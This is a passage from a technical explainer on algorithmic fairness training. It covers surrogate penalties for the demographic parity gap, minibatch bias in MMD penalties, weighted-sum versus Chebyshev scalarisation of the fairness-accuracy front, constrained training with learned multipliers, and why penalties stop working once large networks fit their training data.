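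Tighter relaxations have their own problems. Wu and colleagues proposed a convex upper bound and a concave lower bound on the gap, with a guarantee that the real gap stays within chosen limits. On the toy dataset of Lohaus and colleagues, no classifier could satisfy both bounds unless the limits were above about 1.13. A gap can't exceed 1, so the guarantee ruled nothing out there. Another guarantee, from Donini and colleagues, depends on a condition that an engineer can check only after training, when, as Lohaus and colleagues point out, it is just as easy to measure the gap itself.

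### When a surrogate does bound the gap

A difference in mean scores does limit the gap if nobody scores close to the threshold. Suppose every accepted person scores at least 1 − γ and every rejected person at most γ. Let A be the group with the higher acceptance rate, and write r_A and r_B for the two rates. Group A's mean score is then at least r_A(1 − γ), and group B's is at most r_B + (1 − r_B)γ. If the means differ by no more than ε, subtracting one from the other gives

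gap ≤ (ε + γ) / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.074. Squeezing the scores breaks the condition that this guarantee depends on. For the squeezed scores, ε is 0.04 and γ is 0.49, which gives a useless limit of 1.04.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) state a stronger bound of ε/2 + γ in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*. Their proof assumes a surrogate that runs from −1 to 1, but theirs runs from 0 to 1, and for that range the bound cannot hold. When γ is practically zero, the scores are practically the same as the decisions, so the gap is about ε, not ε/2. They also allow for some people near the threshold, each of whom loosens the bound by at most half a person's share of their group. This allowance is still valid for a surrogate that runs from 0 to 1.

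They also found that, with a linear surrogate, 7.6% of the test records in Adult and 5.1% in COMPAS were very far from the threshold, like the person with the extra 50 in the example above. The model had accepted nearly all of these people. A surrogate with no upper limit lets these few people dominate the group averages. A sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that produces ordinary scores, caps each person's contribution at 1.

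Some distances between groups limit the gap in decisions without any condition on the scores. One is the total variation between the groups' score distributions, which limits the gap at every threshold. In the example, it stays at its maximum of 1 as the groups' scores move closer together. Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, estimate total variation by training a second classifier to guess people's groups from the first model's internal representation. If the groups are equally common, the best possible classifier guesses correctly with probability (1 + total variation) / 2. A weaker classifier underestimates total variation and makes the model look fairer than it is. The estimate works as a check after training, but total variation is still a poor penalty because its gradient vanishes.

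### Small batches add a bias

So far the penalty has been an exact function of the scores. In practice, a network trains on small random batches. The prediction loss is an average over examples, so its gradient on a batch is correct on average. MMD² compares examples with one another, and the self-comparisons in the usual formula make it too high on average. The formula's expected value on a batch is

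MMD² + (1 − k_A) / m + (1 − k_B) / n

where m and n are the numbers of people from each group in the batch, and k_A and k_B are the average similarities between two different members of the same group. The two extra terms shrink when a group's scores move closer together. A gradient from small batches therefore pushes towards squeezing even when the groups' distributions already match. With four people from each group instead of the 32 in the earlier example, the extra terms grow from 0.03 to 0.25.

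Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, in *Metrizing Fairness*, prove that batch estimates of a whole family of distances, including the Wasserstein distance, are too high on average in this way. For squared MMD they give an unbiased replacement, which leaves out the self-comparisons:

Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (mn)

The first two sums run only over pairs of different people. For the original scores {0.2, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.8}, this gives 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.444 = 0.77 instead of 1.16. When the groups are alike, the estimate can be negative, and these negative values offset the positive ones so that the average is correct.

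The formula needs at least two people from each group. If examples arrive in random order, Rychener and colleagues keep adding to a batch until it has them. But this creates a new bias, because a batch that runs past its target size always ends with someone from the rarer group, who would then count too heavily in the prediction loss. They correct for this by counting that group's two members together as one person. An engineer who can draw a fixed number from each group, as MinDiff does, only needs to leave out the self-comparisons.

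On four classification datasets, the team scored each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against unfairness, where larger is better. Their method did best on Adult (0.84, against 0.80 for the runner-up) and on a dataset about crime in US communities (0.83 against 0.82). It came a close second on a drug-use dataset and was 0.01 behind two rivals on COMPAS. The rivals also used different penalties, so these results do not isolate the effect of the unbiased gradient. The team also measured unfairness by the largest gap at any threshold, which disadvantages a rival that smooths the decisions at one threshold.

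A simulation comes closer to the question. A model predicted a number from streaming data, and the relationship between them changed halfway through. With a Wasserstein penalty, whose batch gradient is biased, the model learned quickly on batches of four, but after the change its error levelled off higher than with batches of 50. With an unbiased energy distance, a relative of MMD, the small batches gave better results throughout. This fits the theory, but a direct test would compare biased and unbiased versions of the same penalty.

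An unbiased estimate of MMD² removes only the extra push towards squeezing the scores together. Some push remains because squeezing them also lowers the exact penalty.

### Closing the distance between scores and decisions

One remedy is to make the surrogate more like a threshold. Yao and colleagues multiply a person's signed distance from the decision boundary by a number w before applying the sigmoid. If we do the same with log-odds, the difference in means for the squeezed scores in the example is 0.04 at w = 1, 0.37 at w = 10 and 0.98 at w = 100, close to the true gap of 1. But at w = 100 the curve is practically flat at the original scores of 0.2 and 0.4, so the penalty can no longer move them. A model can also still reduce the penalty by squeezing the scores far enough, which in the example never raises the prediction loss by more than 0.106, however large w is. In tests on Adult,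 COMPAS and a bank-marketing dataset, the sharper sigmoid generally gave smaller and more stable gaps than surrogates without an upper limit. The best way to choose w is still an open question.

SearchFair, the method that Lohaus and colleagues propose, relies less on the surrogate, which only has to push the gap in the right direction. Its penalty is convex and has no absolute value, so a light weight leaves one group ahead and a heavy weight puts the other ahead. Under fairly mild conditions, including a strongly convex objective, the real gap changes continuously with the weight, so some weight in between makes it zero. SearchFair trains a model, measures the gap in its decisions, adjusts the weight and repeats, halving the range of weights each time. Across six datasets it reliably reached gaps near zero, and only one rival, a non-convex method, matched it. SearchFair doesn't guarantee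 accuracy, and for demographic parity on Adult it ended up close to the constant classifier. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) instead gives up convexity and sets limits on surrogates that can follow the decisions more closely.

If a penalty has pushed most scores below 0.5, the gap may have shrunk only because the model now accepts almost no one. Engineers can check this by lowering the threshold after training until the model accepts the same share of people as before, and they should do so before comparing penalty weights. But one shared threshold cannot undo an unfair ranking. In the squeezed example, every threshold that accepts some people and rejects others leaves a gap of at least 0.5, as it did before the squeezing.

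Whatever the method, the only direct evidence is the gap in decisions on data that played no part in training. This takes more data than one might expect. Yao and colleagues show that the standard error of a measured demographic parity gap is at most

½ √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people tested in each group. With 1,000 in each, that is up to 2.2 percentage points, and guaranteeing a standard error of one point takes 5,000 in each. Equality of opportunity needs still larger samples, because only people with the relevant label count. And if an engineer tries fifty penalty weights and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap, part of that result is luck, so the final figure should come from a fresh set of people.

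## Why does varying the weight not trace the whole tradeoff curve?

Minimising a weighted sum can find only some of the points on the Pareto front, so training at a hundred values of λ could miss good models even if the penalty equalled the gap in decisions and training always found the true minimum.

### What a straight line can touch

Each achievable model is a point on a graph, with its gap on the horizontal axis and its error (one minus accuracy) on the vertical axis. All points with the same total, error + λ × gap, lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, more steeply when λ is larger. Minimising the total means sliding this line down to the last achievable model it touches, which is the model that training returns. Changing λ tilts the line and may change which model it touches last. But the line never touches a model inside a dent in the lower edge of the achievable set last,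 because it can always slide further down to a model at one side of the dent.

Three models are enough to make a dent:

| Model | Error | Gap | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 0.45 | Total at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.270 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.234 | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| C | 0.24 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

None of the three dominates another, since lower error always comes with a larger gap. But B never has the lowest total, because it beats A only when λ is above 0.5 and beats C only when λ is below 0.375.

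Optimisation researchers call any rule that turns several objectives into one number a scalarisation, and the weighted sum is linear scalarisation. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls a point like B "unsupported", meaning that nothing dominates it but no weighted sum selects it. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that almost every method of building fairness into training minimises an error plus a weighted unfairness term, so almost all share this limitation. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2025), in *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators*, train a network that edits other networks to make them fairer. They also use a weighted sum, but assume that every point on the front has a λ that reaches it.

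*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which three policies score (0, 0.7), (0.4, 0.66) and (1, 0.5) on two kinds of unfairness. No weighted sum of these scores selects the middle policy. However, the paper's formula for the outcomes gives the last policy a second score of 0.9, not 0.5, so the other two policies would dominate it. The printed numbers illustrate the geometry correctly, but the simulation behind them doesn't produce a dent.

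### The Chebyshev rule

Chebyshev scalarisation replaces the sum with a maximum. It measures how far a model falls short of the best achievable value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the larger result:

max( error − lowest error, w × gap )

The lowest error in the example is 0.15 and the lowest gap is 0. With w = 1:

| Model | Shortfall in error | Shortfall in gap | Larger of the two |
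|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

B is the best choice for any w between 0.3 and 1.125, while A is best below that range and C is best above it. On the graph, points with equal values form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can reach into a dent in the tradeoff curve.

This rule does not assume that the objectives add up to a constant, although Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid Neural Pareto Front (HNPF)*, object that Wei and Niethammer's use of it does. The rule can select A, B and C even though their error and gap add up to 0.35, 0.29 and 0.24 respectively. It does need the best achievable value of each objective, which an engineer can only estimate by training for that objective alone.

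A more serious weakness is that the rule ignores the smaller shortfall. At w = 0.5, B has a value of 0.06, entirely because of its error. A model with the same error and a gap of 0.10 would also have a value of 0.06, although B dominates it. Bian and colleagues use a second criterion to break such ties.

### Does the weighted sum miss anything worth having?

There is a strong reply on behalf of the weighted sum. Suppose the lender tosses a weighted coin for each applicant and uses model A 40% of the time and model C 60% of the time. The expected results are

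error = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.204

gap = 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08

This mixture has the same gap as B and a lower error, so it dominates B. Mixing two models can produce every point on the straight line between them, so any model in a dent is dominated by some mixture. Once mixtures count as models, the front has no dents, and the weighted sum misses only these dominated models.

The obvious objection is that a coin toss could give two identical applicants different decisions. Wei and Niethammer mention this arbitrariness as one reason to reject a fully randomised classifier. A lender that had to explain each refusal might well prefer B and accept the extra 0.6 points of error.

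But a model can imitate the coin without randomness. The lender could use A for applicants whose recorded income ends in 00 to 39 cents and C for everyone else. If those digits are unrelated to repayment and group, the error and gap are practically the same as with the coin. This rule is as arbitrary as the coin, but it shows that a flexible enough deterministic model can fill in the dent. Barthakur and Chamon (2025) prove a general version in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*. Suppose the class of models is rich enough that any two can be combined, with one handling part of the population and the other the rest. If no single description covers a noticeable share of people, the achievable combinations of loss and unfairness form a convex set, meaning one without dents.

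The best possible classifiers do not even need splicing. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, study the Bayes-optimal front, the one available to a lender who knows each applicant's true probability of repaying and may use the applicant's group. For demographic parity, every classifier on this front simply applies one threshold per group:

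favoured group: ½ + λ / (2 × its share of the population)

other group: ½ − λ / (2 × its share of the population)

If men make up 2/3 of the population and women 1/3, roughly as in Adult, λ = 0.1 gives thresholds of 0.575 for men and 0.35 for women. As λ rises, the thresholds move apart, the gap falls and the error rises. Sharma and colleagues show that this front is convex, that each point on it can be reached with some λ, and that λ never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population. In this example even 1/3 is more than enough, because at that weight the threshold for women is zero and the lender accepts every woman.

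Real training departs from this ideal in several ways. A logistic regression can't splice two models together at an arbitrary place, so its front can have dents. A surrogate changes what λ trades off, so training might trace the whole front of log loss against penalty and still miss part of the front of accuracy against gap. Training also fails to find the true minimum. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* shows that a weighted sum of the groups' losses can trace the whole front, or come arbitrarily close to every point on it, if each loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with no flat parts), but a neural network's loss is not strongly convex.

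Sharma and colleagues' experiments suggest that imperfect training is one reason methods miss the ideal front. They estimated that front on artificial data, on images labelled by many people, and on the Adult dataset, then compared it with the curves that published methods produced. Many methods fell clearly short of the lowest possible error even with no fairness requirement, so a non-convex region of the front cannot explain the shortfall. For Adult, however, the "true" probabilities came from a logistic regression, so the estimated front depends on that model's accuracy.

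### Why λ can jump along a convex front

Mixtures fill in the dent, but an engineer still cannot reach every point on the front by adjusting λ. The example's front becomes a straight line from A to C, on which each point of gap removed adds 0.45 points of error. The weighted sum selects A when λ is below 0.45 and C when it is above. At exactly 0.45, A, C and all their mixtures have the same total, so minimising the sum does not determine which to use. An engineer who wants a gap of 0.08 has to choose the mixture's proportions directly, because no λ singles out that point.

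The ideal front has straight stretches when many people share a description. Suppose 1,000 men all have a 0.6 probability of repaying. At a share of 2/3, the threshold for men passes 0.6 when λ passes 0.133, and all 1,000 decisions change at once. This is why Sharma and colleagues assume the probabilities are spread continuously.

A front that is only nearly straight causes almost as much trouble. Suppose the lowest achievable error at each gap g between 0 and 0.20 is

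error = 0.24 − 0.47g + 0.1g²

This curve runs from C to A with a slight bend. The weighted sum now has a single best point for each λ:

| λ | Gap of the selected model |
|---|---|
| 0.43 or less | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 0.47 or more | 0 |

The entire tradeoff happens between λ = 0.43 and λ = 0.47, so an engineer who trained eleven models at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would get only two different results.

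Squaring the gap solves this problem. Along the straight line from A to C, minimising error + λ × gap² gives a gap of 0.225/λ, so the gap changes smoothly and λ = 2.8 gives the desired 0.08. If mixtures are not allowed, squaring also makes it possible to select B, which has the lowest total at any λ between about 1.8 and 4.7. But the gap never quite reaches zero. Reducing it to 0.01 takes λ = 22.5, and reducing it to 0.001 takes λ = 225. Because the prejudice index and wide-kernel MMD² both behave roughly like squared gaps, they are less prone to jumps than a direct gap penalty.

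### Choosing weights in practice

Evenly spaced weights tend to give clusters of similar models, as in the eleven-model example. Wei and Niethammer advise against them and space their weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Many of their weights still produced nearly identical networks, and they say that how to choose weights when the shape of the front is unknown is an open problem.

Das and Dennis developed normal boundary intersection, which spaces the results instead of the weights. The method draws a line between the two end models, marks evenly spaced points along it, and searches from each mark at right angles to the line until it reaches the edge of the achievable set. According to Singh and colleagues, it also finds points in dents in the curve and does not depend on the scale of the objectives. But it takes a lot of computation. Two related methods took about 18 hours on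 a test problem with only 30 variables, and even a small neural network has thousands.

A weight that works on one dataset may be useless on another. At the Bayes optimum, the useful range of λ for demographic parity depends on the groups' shares of the population, and its upper limit on Adult is about 0.67. For equality of opportunity, the limit is set by the group whose positives make up the largest share of the population, and it equals that share. In Adult, that group is men, and high-earning men are about 20% of the people, so the limit drops to about 0.20. These figures apply when λ multiplies the gap itself. Surrogates for the gap have different scales, which is one reason published weights range from below 1 to more than 30.

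Rescaling the objectives helps, and Wei and Niethammer found it crucial. They first train one network for accuracy alone and another for fairness alone, then use the smallest and largest values of each objective seen during training to rescale both to roughly 0 to 1. But rescaling doesn't reveal the shape of the tradeoff curve, which also varies between datasets. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, found that reaching near-perfect fairness reduced accuracy much less on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, than on COMPAS. The demographic parity gap rose gradually with accuracy on Adult and COMPAS, but rose sharply on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, once accuracy passed 90%. Taufiq and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to set one fairness target for every dataset.

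A heavier weight doesn't always give a smaller gap. The only guarantee is that it won't raise the penalty on the training data, and that holds only if training finds the true minimum. If the penalty is signed, as in SearchFair and in the Bayes-optimal analysis, too heavy a weight puts the other group ahead. Error keeps rising after the gap reaches zero, so every model past that point is dominated by the one with no gap. Very heavy weights can also produce dominated models for other reasons. For example, the correlation penalty, MinDiff's predecessor, produced networks with an accuracy of 0.65 on Adult.

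Random variation can also hide the true order of the models. Suppose two neighbouring weights produce models whose true accuracies differ by 0.2 points, and the random starting point of training adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points to each. The worse model will then look better in almost four out of ten comparisons. The test data add more noise. When Taufiq and colleagues evaluated one trained model on two samples from COMPAS, one curve looked clearly worse than the other at accuracies between 62% and 66%. A reader who did not know that both curves came from the same model might have concluded that one method was better.

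Their remedy is to put confidence intervals around the curve. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which says that with probability at least 1 − α, a model's true accuracy lies within

√( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

of its accuracy on n test records. With 1,000 records and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points either way, more than many fairness methods lose over the useful part of their curves. Taufiq and colleagues also use tighter intervals. Across their datasets and criteria, sampling error could not explain the poor results of 45% of the models from an adversarial method. The same was true of 14% and 33% of the models from two penalties that compare group averages, and of only 3% of those from a penalty based on kernel density estimation.

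### Wei and Niethammer's experiment

To test the Chebyshev rule, Wei and Niethammer used Adult, once with sex and once with race as the sensitive attribute, and a dataset of criminal defendants, with race. They measured unfairness as a difference in average scores that gives most weight to people whose other features make their group hard to guess. In training they applied the same comparison to the network's hidden layers. They tried 15 weights on each of 100 random splits of the data, which gave 1,500 networks per method and dataset, and then discarded every network that another one dominated. These are the numbers that remained:

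| Method | Adult, sex | Adult, race | Defendants, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, last hidden layer | 44 | 33 | 89 |
| Chebyshev, all hidden layers | 27 | 27 | 53 |
| Adversarial | 13 | 9 | 27 |

Wei and Niethammer chose adversarial training to represent existing methods. In their version, a second network sees only the score. They conclude that adversarial training is less able to produce a front that spans the range from accurate to fair.

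The experiment doesn't show that the maximum is better than the sum, because it didn't include a network trained to minimise a weighted sum of the same two terms. The adversarial method differs in its penalty and training procedure as well as in its scalarisation. It was also at a disadvantage because the table compares every method on the measure of unfairness that the Chebyshev networks were trained on.

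The number of non-dominated networks is a weak measure, because a method can produce 44 that are all close together, or all worse than another method's 13. Wei and Niethammer also pooled networks tested on different splits, so a network could count as non-dominated because its test set happened to be easy.

Even in the best Chebyshev run, only 89 of 1,500 networks (6%) were undominated, and on Adult the share was 2% to 3%. Some networks will be dominated when 100 of them share each weight. Wei and Niethammer think the dominated networks probably result from imperfect optimisation, which would affect a weighted sum in the same way.

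### Fixing the gap and learning the weight

Since nobody knows in advance which λ leads to which gap, an engineer can instead specify the gap and let training find the weight. This is constrained training, and the weight that it learns is called a multiplier. After each round, the program measures the gap and adjusts the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + step size × (gap − target)

The multiplier λ rises when the gap is above the target, so the next round penalises the gap more heavily, and it falls when the gap is below the target. It settles only when the gap equals the target.

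With a target of 0.08, a step size of 1 and a starting λ of 0, the first four rounds in the three-model example return A, whose gap is 0.12 above the target, so λ climbs to 0.48. That is above 0.45, so the next round returns C, whose gap is 0.08 below the target, and λ drops to 0.40. λ then cycles through 0.40, 0.52, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.48, and training returns A, C, A, C and C. Each cycle returns A twice and C three times, which is the 40:60 mixture that gives a gap of 0.08.

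The method therefore finds the right mixture, but no single round produces a model with the right gap. Barthakur and Chamon's guarantee covers the average over all rounds, and they note that recovering one good model that meets the constraint can be hard. In practice, they take a single small training step per round instead of training to the minimum. In their experiments, this produced models that met the constraints without mixing.

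They prove that for sufficiently rich models the learned multipliers come close to solving the constrained problem, even though the problem is not convex. The error in their bound shrinks as the model becomes more flexible and the dataset grows, and it is larger when the loss is very sensitive to the constraint. The multiplier is approximately the amount by which the loss would fall per unit of gap if the engineer relaxed the target slightly. On the nearly straight front above, a target of 0.08 gives a multiplier of 0.454, the slope of the front at that point. If no model can reach the target, the multiplier keeps growing, which is a sign that the target is impossible.

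Learning the weights saves the most effort when there are several groups. Each group needs its own weight, and trying every combination of 15 values for four groups would mean training 50,625 models. Constrained training adjusts all four weights in one run.

Barthakur and Chamon tested the method on COMPAS, using ten random splits. They replaced the decision threshold with a steep sigmoid and required each group's rate of positive decisions to equal the overall rate. Requiring exact equality gave the smallest difference between groups. Allowing a tolerance of 0.0001 gave almost the same result, but a tolerance of 0.01 left a noticeably larger difference. The constraint applies to smoothed decisions on the training data, so even requiring exact equality leaves some gap on new people.

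The same method can prescribe the rate of positive decisions, for example by requiring that half of every group get one. With a prescribed rate of 0.5, test accuracy matched that of the model with demographic parity alone, and the difference between groups was similar. Rates of 0.1 and 0.9 produced nearly constant classifiers. Prescribing the rate directly stops a model from closing the gap by accepting hardly anyone, which an ordinary penalty does not prevent.

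The guarantees no longer hold if the constraint is written as "squared gap = 0", even though this looks equivalent. The squared gap has zero slope where the gap is zero, so there may be no finite multiplier large enough to keep the gap at zero, just as no finite weight on the squared penalty removed the whole gap in the earlier example.

### One network for every weight

A constraint gives one model for one target. An engineer who wants to see the whole curve before choosing can train a single network to cover every weight λ. Taufiq and colleagues do this with You Only Train Once (YOTO). The network takes λ as an extra input, which rescales and shifts the values in its hidden layers. During training, the program repeatedly draws a random λ and minimises the weighted sum for that value. Afterwards, the engineer can enter any λ and get the corresponding classifier without more training.

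Training this network took about 105 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for each of the 40 ordinary networks the team trained for a conventional curve. The resulting curves were consistent with those of the separately trained networks and sometimes better. They were also smoother, which makes sense because all the points come from one training run and share its random variation. But one poor run can spoil the whole curve. As a check, Taufiq and colleagues trained two ordinary networks at random weights and widened their confidence intervals if either did better than the curve. This changed 2 of their 12 curves.

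Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, use two complete sets of network parameters, one meant to be accurate and the other fair. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the blend:

parameters = (1 − α) × accurate set + α × fair set

For each training batch, the program draws a random α, blends the two sets, and minimises the prediction loss plus α times the difference in the groups' mean scores. A further term keeps the two sets from becoming too similar. Training needs twice the memory of one ordinary network and takes 36% longer on average. On most datasets, the method's tradeoff curve coincided with that of 20 separately trained networks.

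The paper reports that covering 100 levels of fairness on an employment dataset takes 3.53 seconds with this method and 425 seconds with separate networks. But its table of running times lists 3.53 seconds for one ordinary network and 4.25 seconds for the new method. The correct comparison is 4.25 seconds for the new method against 353 seconds for 100 separate networks, which still makes the new method about 80 times faster.

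Trying many weights takes little compute with either method, so uneven spacing matters much less. But both still minimise a weighted sum, and neither is designed to find models in a dent in the front. Where the best model jumps as λ changes, a network that responds smoothly to λ will probably pass through intermediate models that may not be on the front.

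## Why do penalties fail in large networks or with few group labels?

Varying λ produces a tradeoff curve only if accuracy and the penalty conflict on the training data. A large enough network can fit every training label, which leaves no errors for an error-based penalty to reduce.

### How a perfect fit switches off the penalty

Suppose the lender trains a network until it scores every past borrower who repaid at 0.999 and every one who defaulted at 0.001. Both error rates are zero in both groups, so there is no gap. MinDiff compares the scores of people with the same label, and those scores are all equal, so the MMD is also zero. The prediction loss is only 0.001. No other model can have a noticeably lower total loss, whether λ is 1 or 1,000, so the tradeoff curve on the training data shrinks to a single point.

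The network will still make mistakes about new applicants, and probably more in the group with fewer training examples. The penalty cannot correct those mistakes, because they don't occur in the training data. Veldanda and colleagues call this an "illusion of fairness".

The penalty does have an effect early in training, before the fit is perfect. In one example that Veldanda and colleagues plot, a large network reached zero prediction loss after about 20,000 of 48,000 training steps. Before the loss reaches zero, the penalty can influence which of the many perfectly fitting networks training reaches, but nothing in the total loss favours one with a small gap on new people.

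Demographic parity penalties escape this problem, because fitting the labels does not give both groups the same rate of positive decisions. In the training images of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24.2% of the women are blond but only 2.0% of the men. A network that labels every image correctly therefore has a parity gap of 22 points, and the penalty still acts to reduce it. Veldanda and colleagues mention this exception but do not test it. A parity penalty also guarantees little about new data, since a large network could reach parity by changing its scores for particular training images it has memorised.

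### Tests at different network sizes

Veldanda and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on two image datasets with MinDiff at λ = 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, ten times each, and compared false negative rates.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and the background serves as the sensitive attribute. A fixed, pretrained network extracts features from each photograph, and a random transformation turns these into between 10 and 10,000 new features. Logistic regression then learns to recognise waterbirds from the new features. With 4,795 training images, the model could fit every label once it had about 400 features.

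Veldanda and colleagues trained networks on CelebA to tell blond hair from other hair, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They varied the network's width, the number of channels in its first block, from 1 to 64. Networks with a width of 11 or more could fit the training labels perfectly.

On Waterbirds, a heavier penalty greatly reduced the gap in small models and cost little accuracy. In large models it changed neither. These are the CelebA results, in percent for error and percentage points for the gap:

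| Width | Gap, λ = 0 | Gap, λ = 1.5 | Error, λ = 0 | Error, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 4.74 | 5.47 |
| 7 | 47.4 | 43.1 | 5.07 | 5.48 |
| 9 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| 13 | 42.8 | 43.1 | 5.52 | 5.67 |
| 19 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 5.36 | 5.45 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 4.99 | 5.40 |

At width 64, the penalty reduced the gap by one point, well within the variation between runs. The test set has 180 blond men, so one point in their false negative rate corresponds to about two people.

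On CelebA, the penalty's effect differs less between small and large networks than the explanation suggests. At width 9, which is too small for a perfect fit, the gap fell by 2.4 points, slightly less than at width 19, which is large enough. Only the smallest network in the table improved a lot, and it still missed blond men far more often than blond women. Heavier penalties might have helped the small networks more, since λ never went above 1.5.

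The penalty still had some effect at width 64, where it raised the error from 4.99% to 5.40%. This probably happened early in training, before the network fitted the labels. Since the gap hardly changed, the result was worse than using no penalty.

### Keeping the training loss above zero

If a perfect fit switches off the penalty, an obvious remedy is to prevent it. Veldanda and colleagues tried three established ways to do this.

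Weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, like the L2 term in the prejudice remover. Early stopping ends training once the loss on separate validation data has been rising for a while. Flooding sets a minimum b for the prediction loss L, by replacing it with

|L − b| + b

Training proceeds normally while the loss L is above b, but when L falls below b, the slope changes sign and the next step raises the loss. The loss therefore stays near b, and the penalty continues to affect training.

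With b = 0.1, the higher of the two levels tested, the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.9 on a typical image. It can still make many errors on a small group. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training images, so if all the remaining loss fell on them, their average loss would be 11.7, which means the network would be almost certain of the wrong class for each.

To compare the remedies, Veldanda and colleagues gave each group its own threshold after training, chosen on validation data to keep the gap in false negative rates within 10 points. They then measured test error. The table shows the results on CelebA, in percent, with λ = 1.5 in every row that uses MinDiff:

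| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| MinDiff | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.001 | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.1 | 6.15 | 5.82 | 6.57 |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.1 | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

At width 64, flooding cut the error from 6.07% to 4.67%, and early stopping worked nearly as well. Without flooding or early stopping, adding MinDiff did not reduce the error at any of the three widths, so an engineer who planned to use separate thresholds anyway would have done better to leave MinDiff out.

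These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from MinDiff, because the table has no network trained with flooding or early stopping but without the penalty, and both methods can improve accuracy on their own. With early stopping at width 64, the error fell from 5.45% at a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 to 4.70% at λ = 1.5, so the penalty probably helped. With flooding, the error fell only from 4.80% to 4.67%, a difference within the margin of error, so most of the improvement with flooding may come from flooding itself.

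The best remedy also depends on the data. On Waterbirds, flooding helped only a little, while early stopping and weight decay helped a lot. Weight decay needs careful tuning, because on CelebA the strength that worked best at width 64 did almost nothing at width 19.

The effect of early stopping depends on which loss the engineer monitors. At width 64 with λ = 1.5, stopping when the prediction loss rose gave an error of 4.70%, but stopping when the total loss rose gave 6.80%, which was worse than not stopping early. This is probably because an untrained network guesses at random and so has almost no gap between groups. The penalty can then rise as the network starts to learn, which would end training too soon.

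Smaller batches slow the fit, so Veldanda and colleagues also tried batches of 8 and 32 instead of 128. This helped only networks that were just about large enough to fit the training data, because a network must be slightly larger to fit the data perfectly with small batches.

### Earlier evidence from X-rays and faces

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, had already found that several penalties did not work in large networks. One of their tests used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, to detect five conditions, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. The table gives the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions:

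| Penalty | Training data | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss in each group | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that a penalty can make a network less fair on new patients than one trained without it. The evidence for this is weak because the test set has only 234 X-rays. If a third of the patients of each sex had a given condition and the true AUC was 0.8 for both sexes, the measured gap in AUC between them would have a standard error of about 0.07. The measured gap would then typically be about 0.05 even though there was no real gap, and the network trained without a penalty had a gap of about that size.

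The validation set has about 45,000 images, none of which were used for training with any of the penalties in the table. The AUC gap on this set was small in every case, and no penalty changed it by more than 0.004, so the safer conclusion is that the penalties made little difference. The results also provide little evidence about whether demographic parity penalties avoid the problem of a perfect fit, because the team measured gaps in AUC and not in the rate of positive decisions.

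Because a network can fit its training data so closely, the team also tried computing the penalties on the validation set instead. The test gaps were 0.054 to 0.091, all larger than without a penalty, though the small test set makes these figures just as uncertain. Even on the validation set, the gap rose slightly, from 0.007 to between 0.008 and 0.010. So besides overfitting, there was a mismatch between the penalties and the AUC gap that the team wanted to reduce.

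Even with the equal-loss penalty, which had the smallest test gap between the sexes, differences in AUC between age groups grew for consolidation, the condition where the gap between the sexes shrank most.

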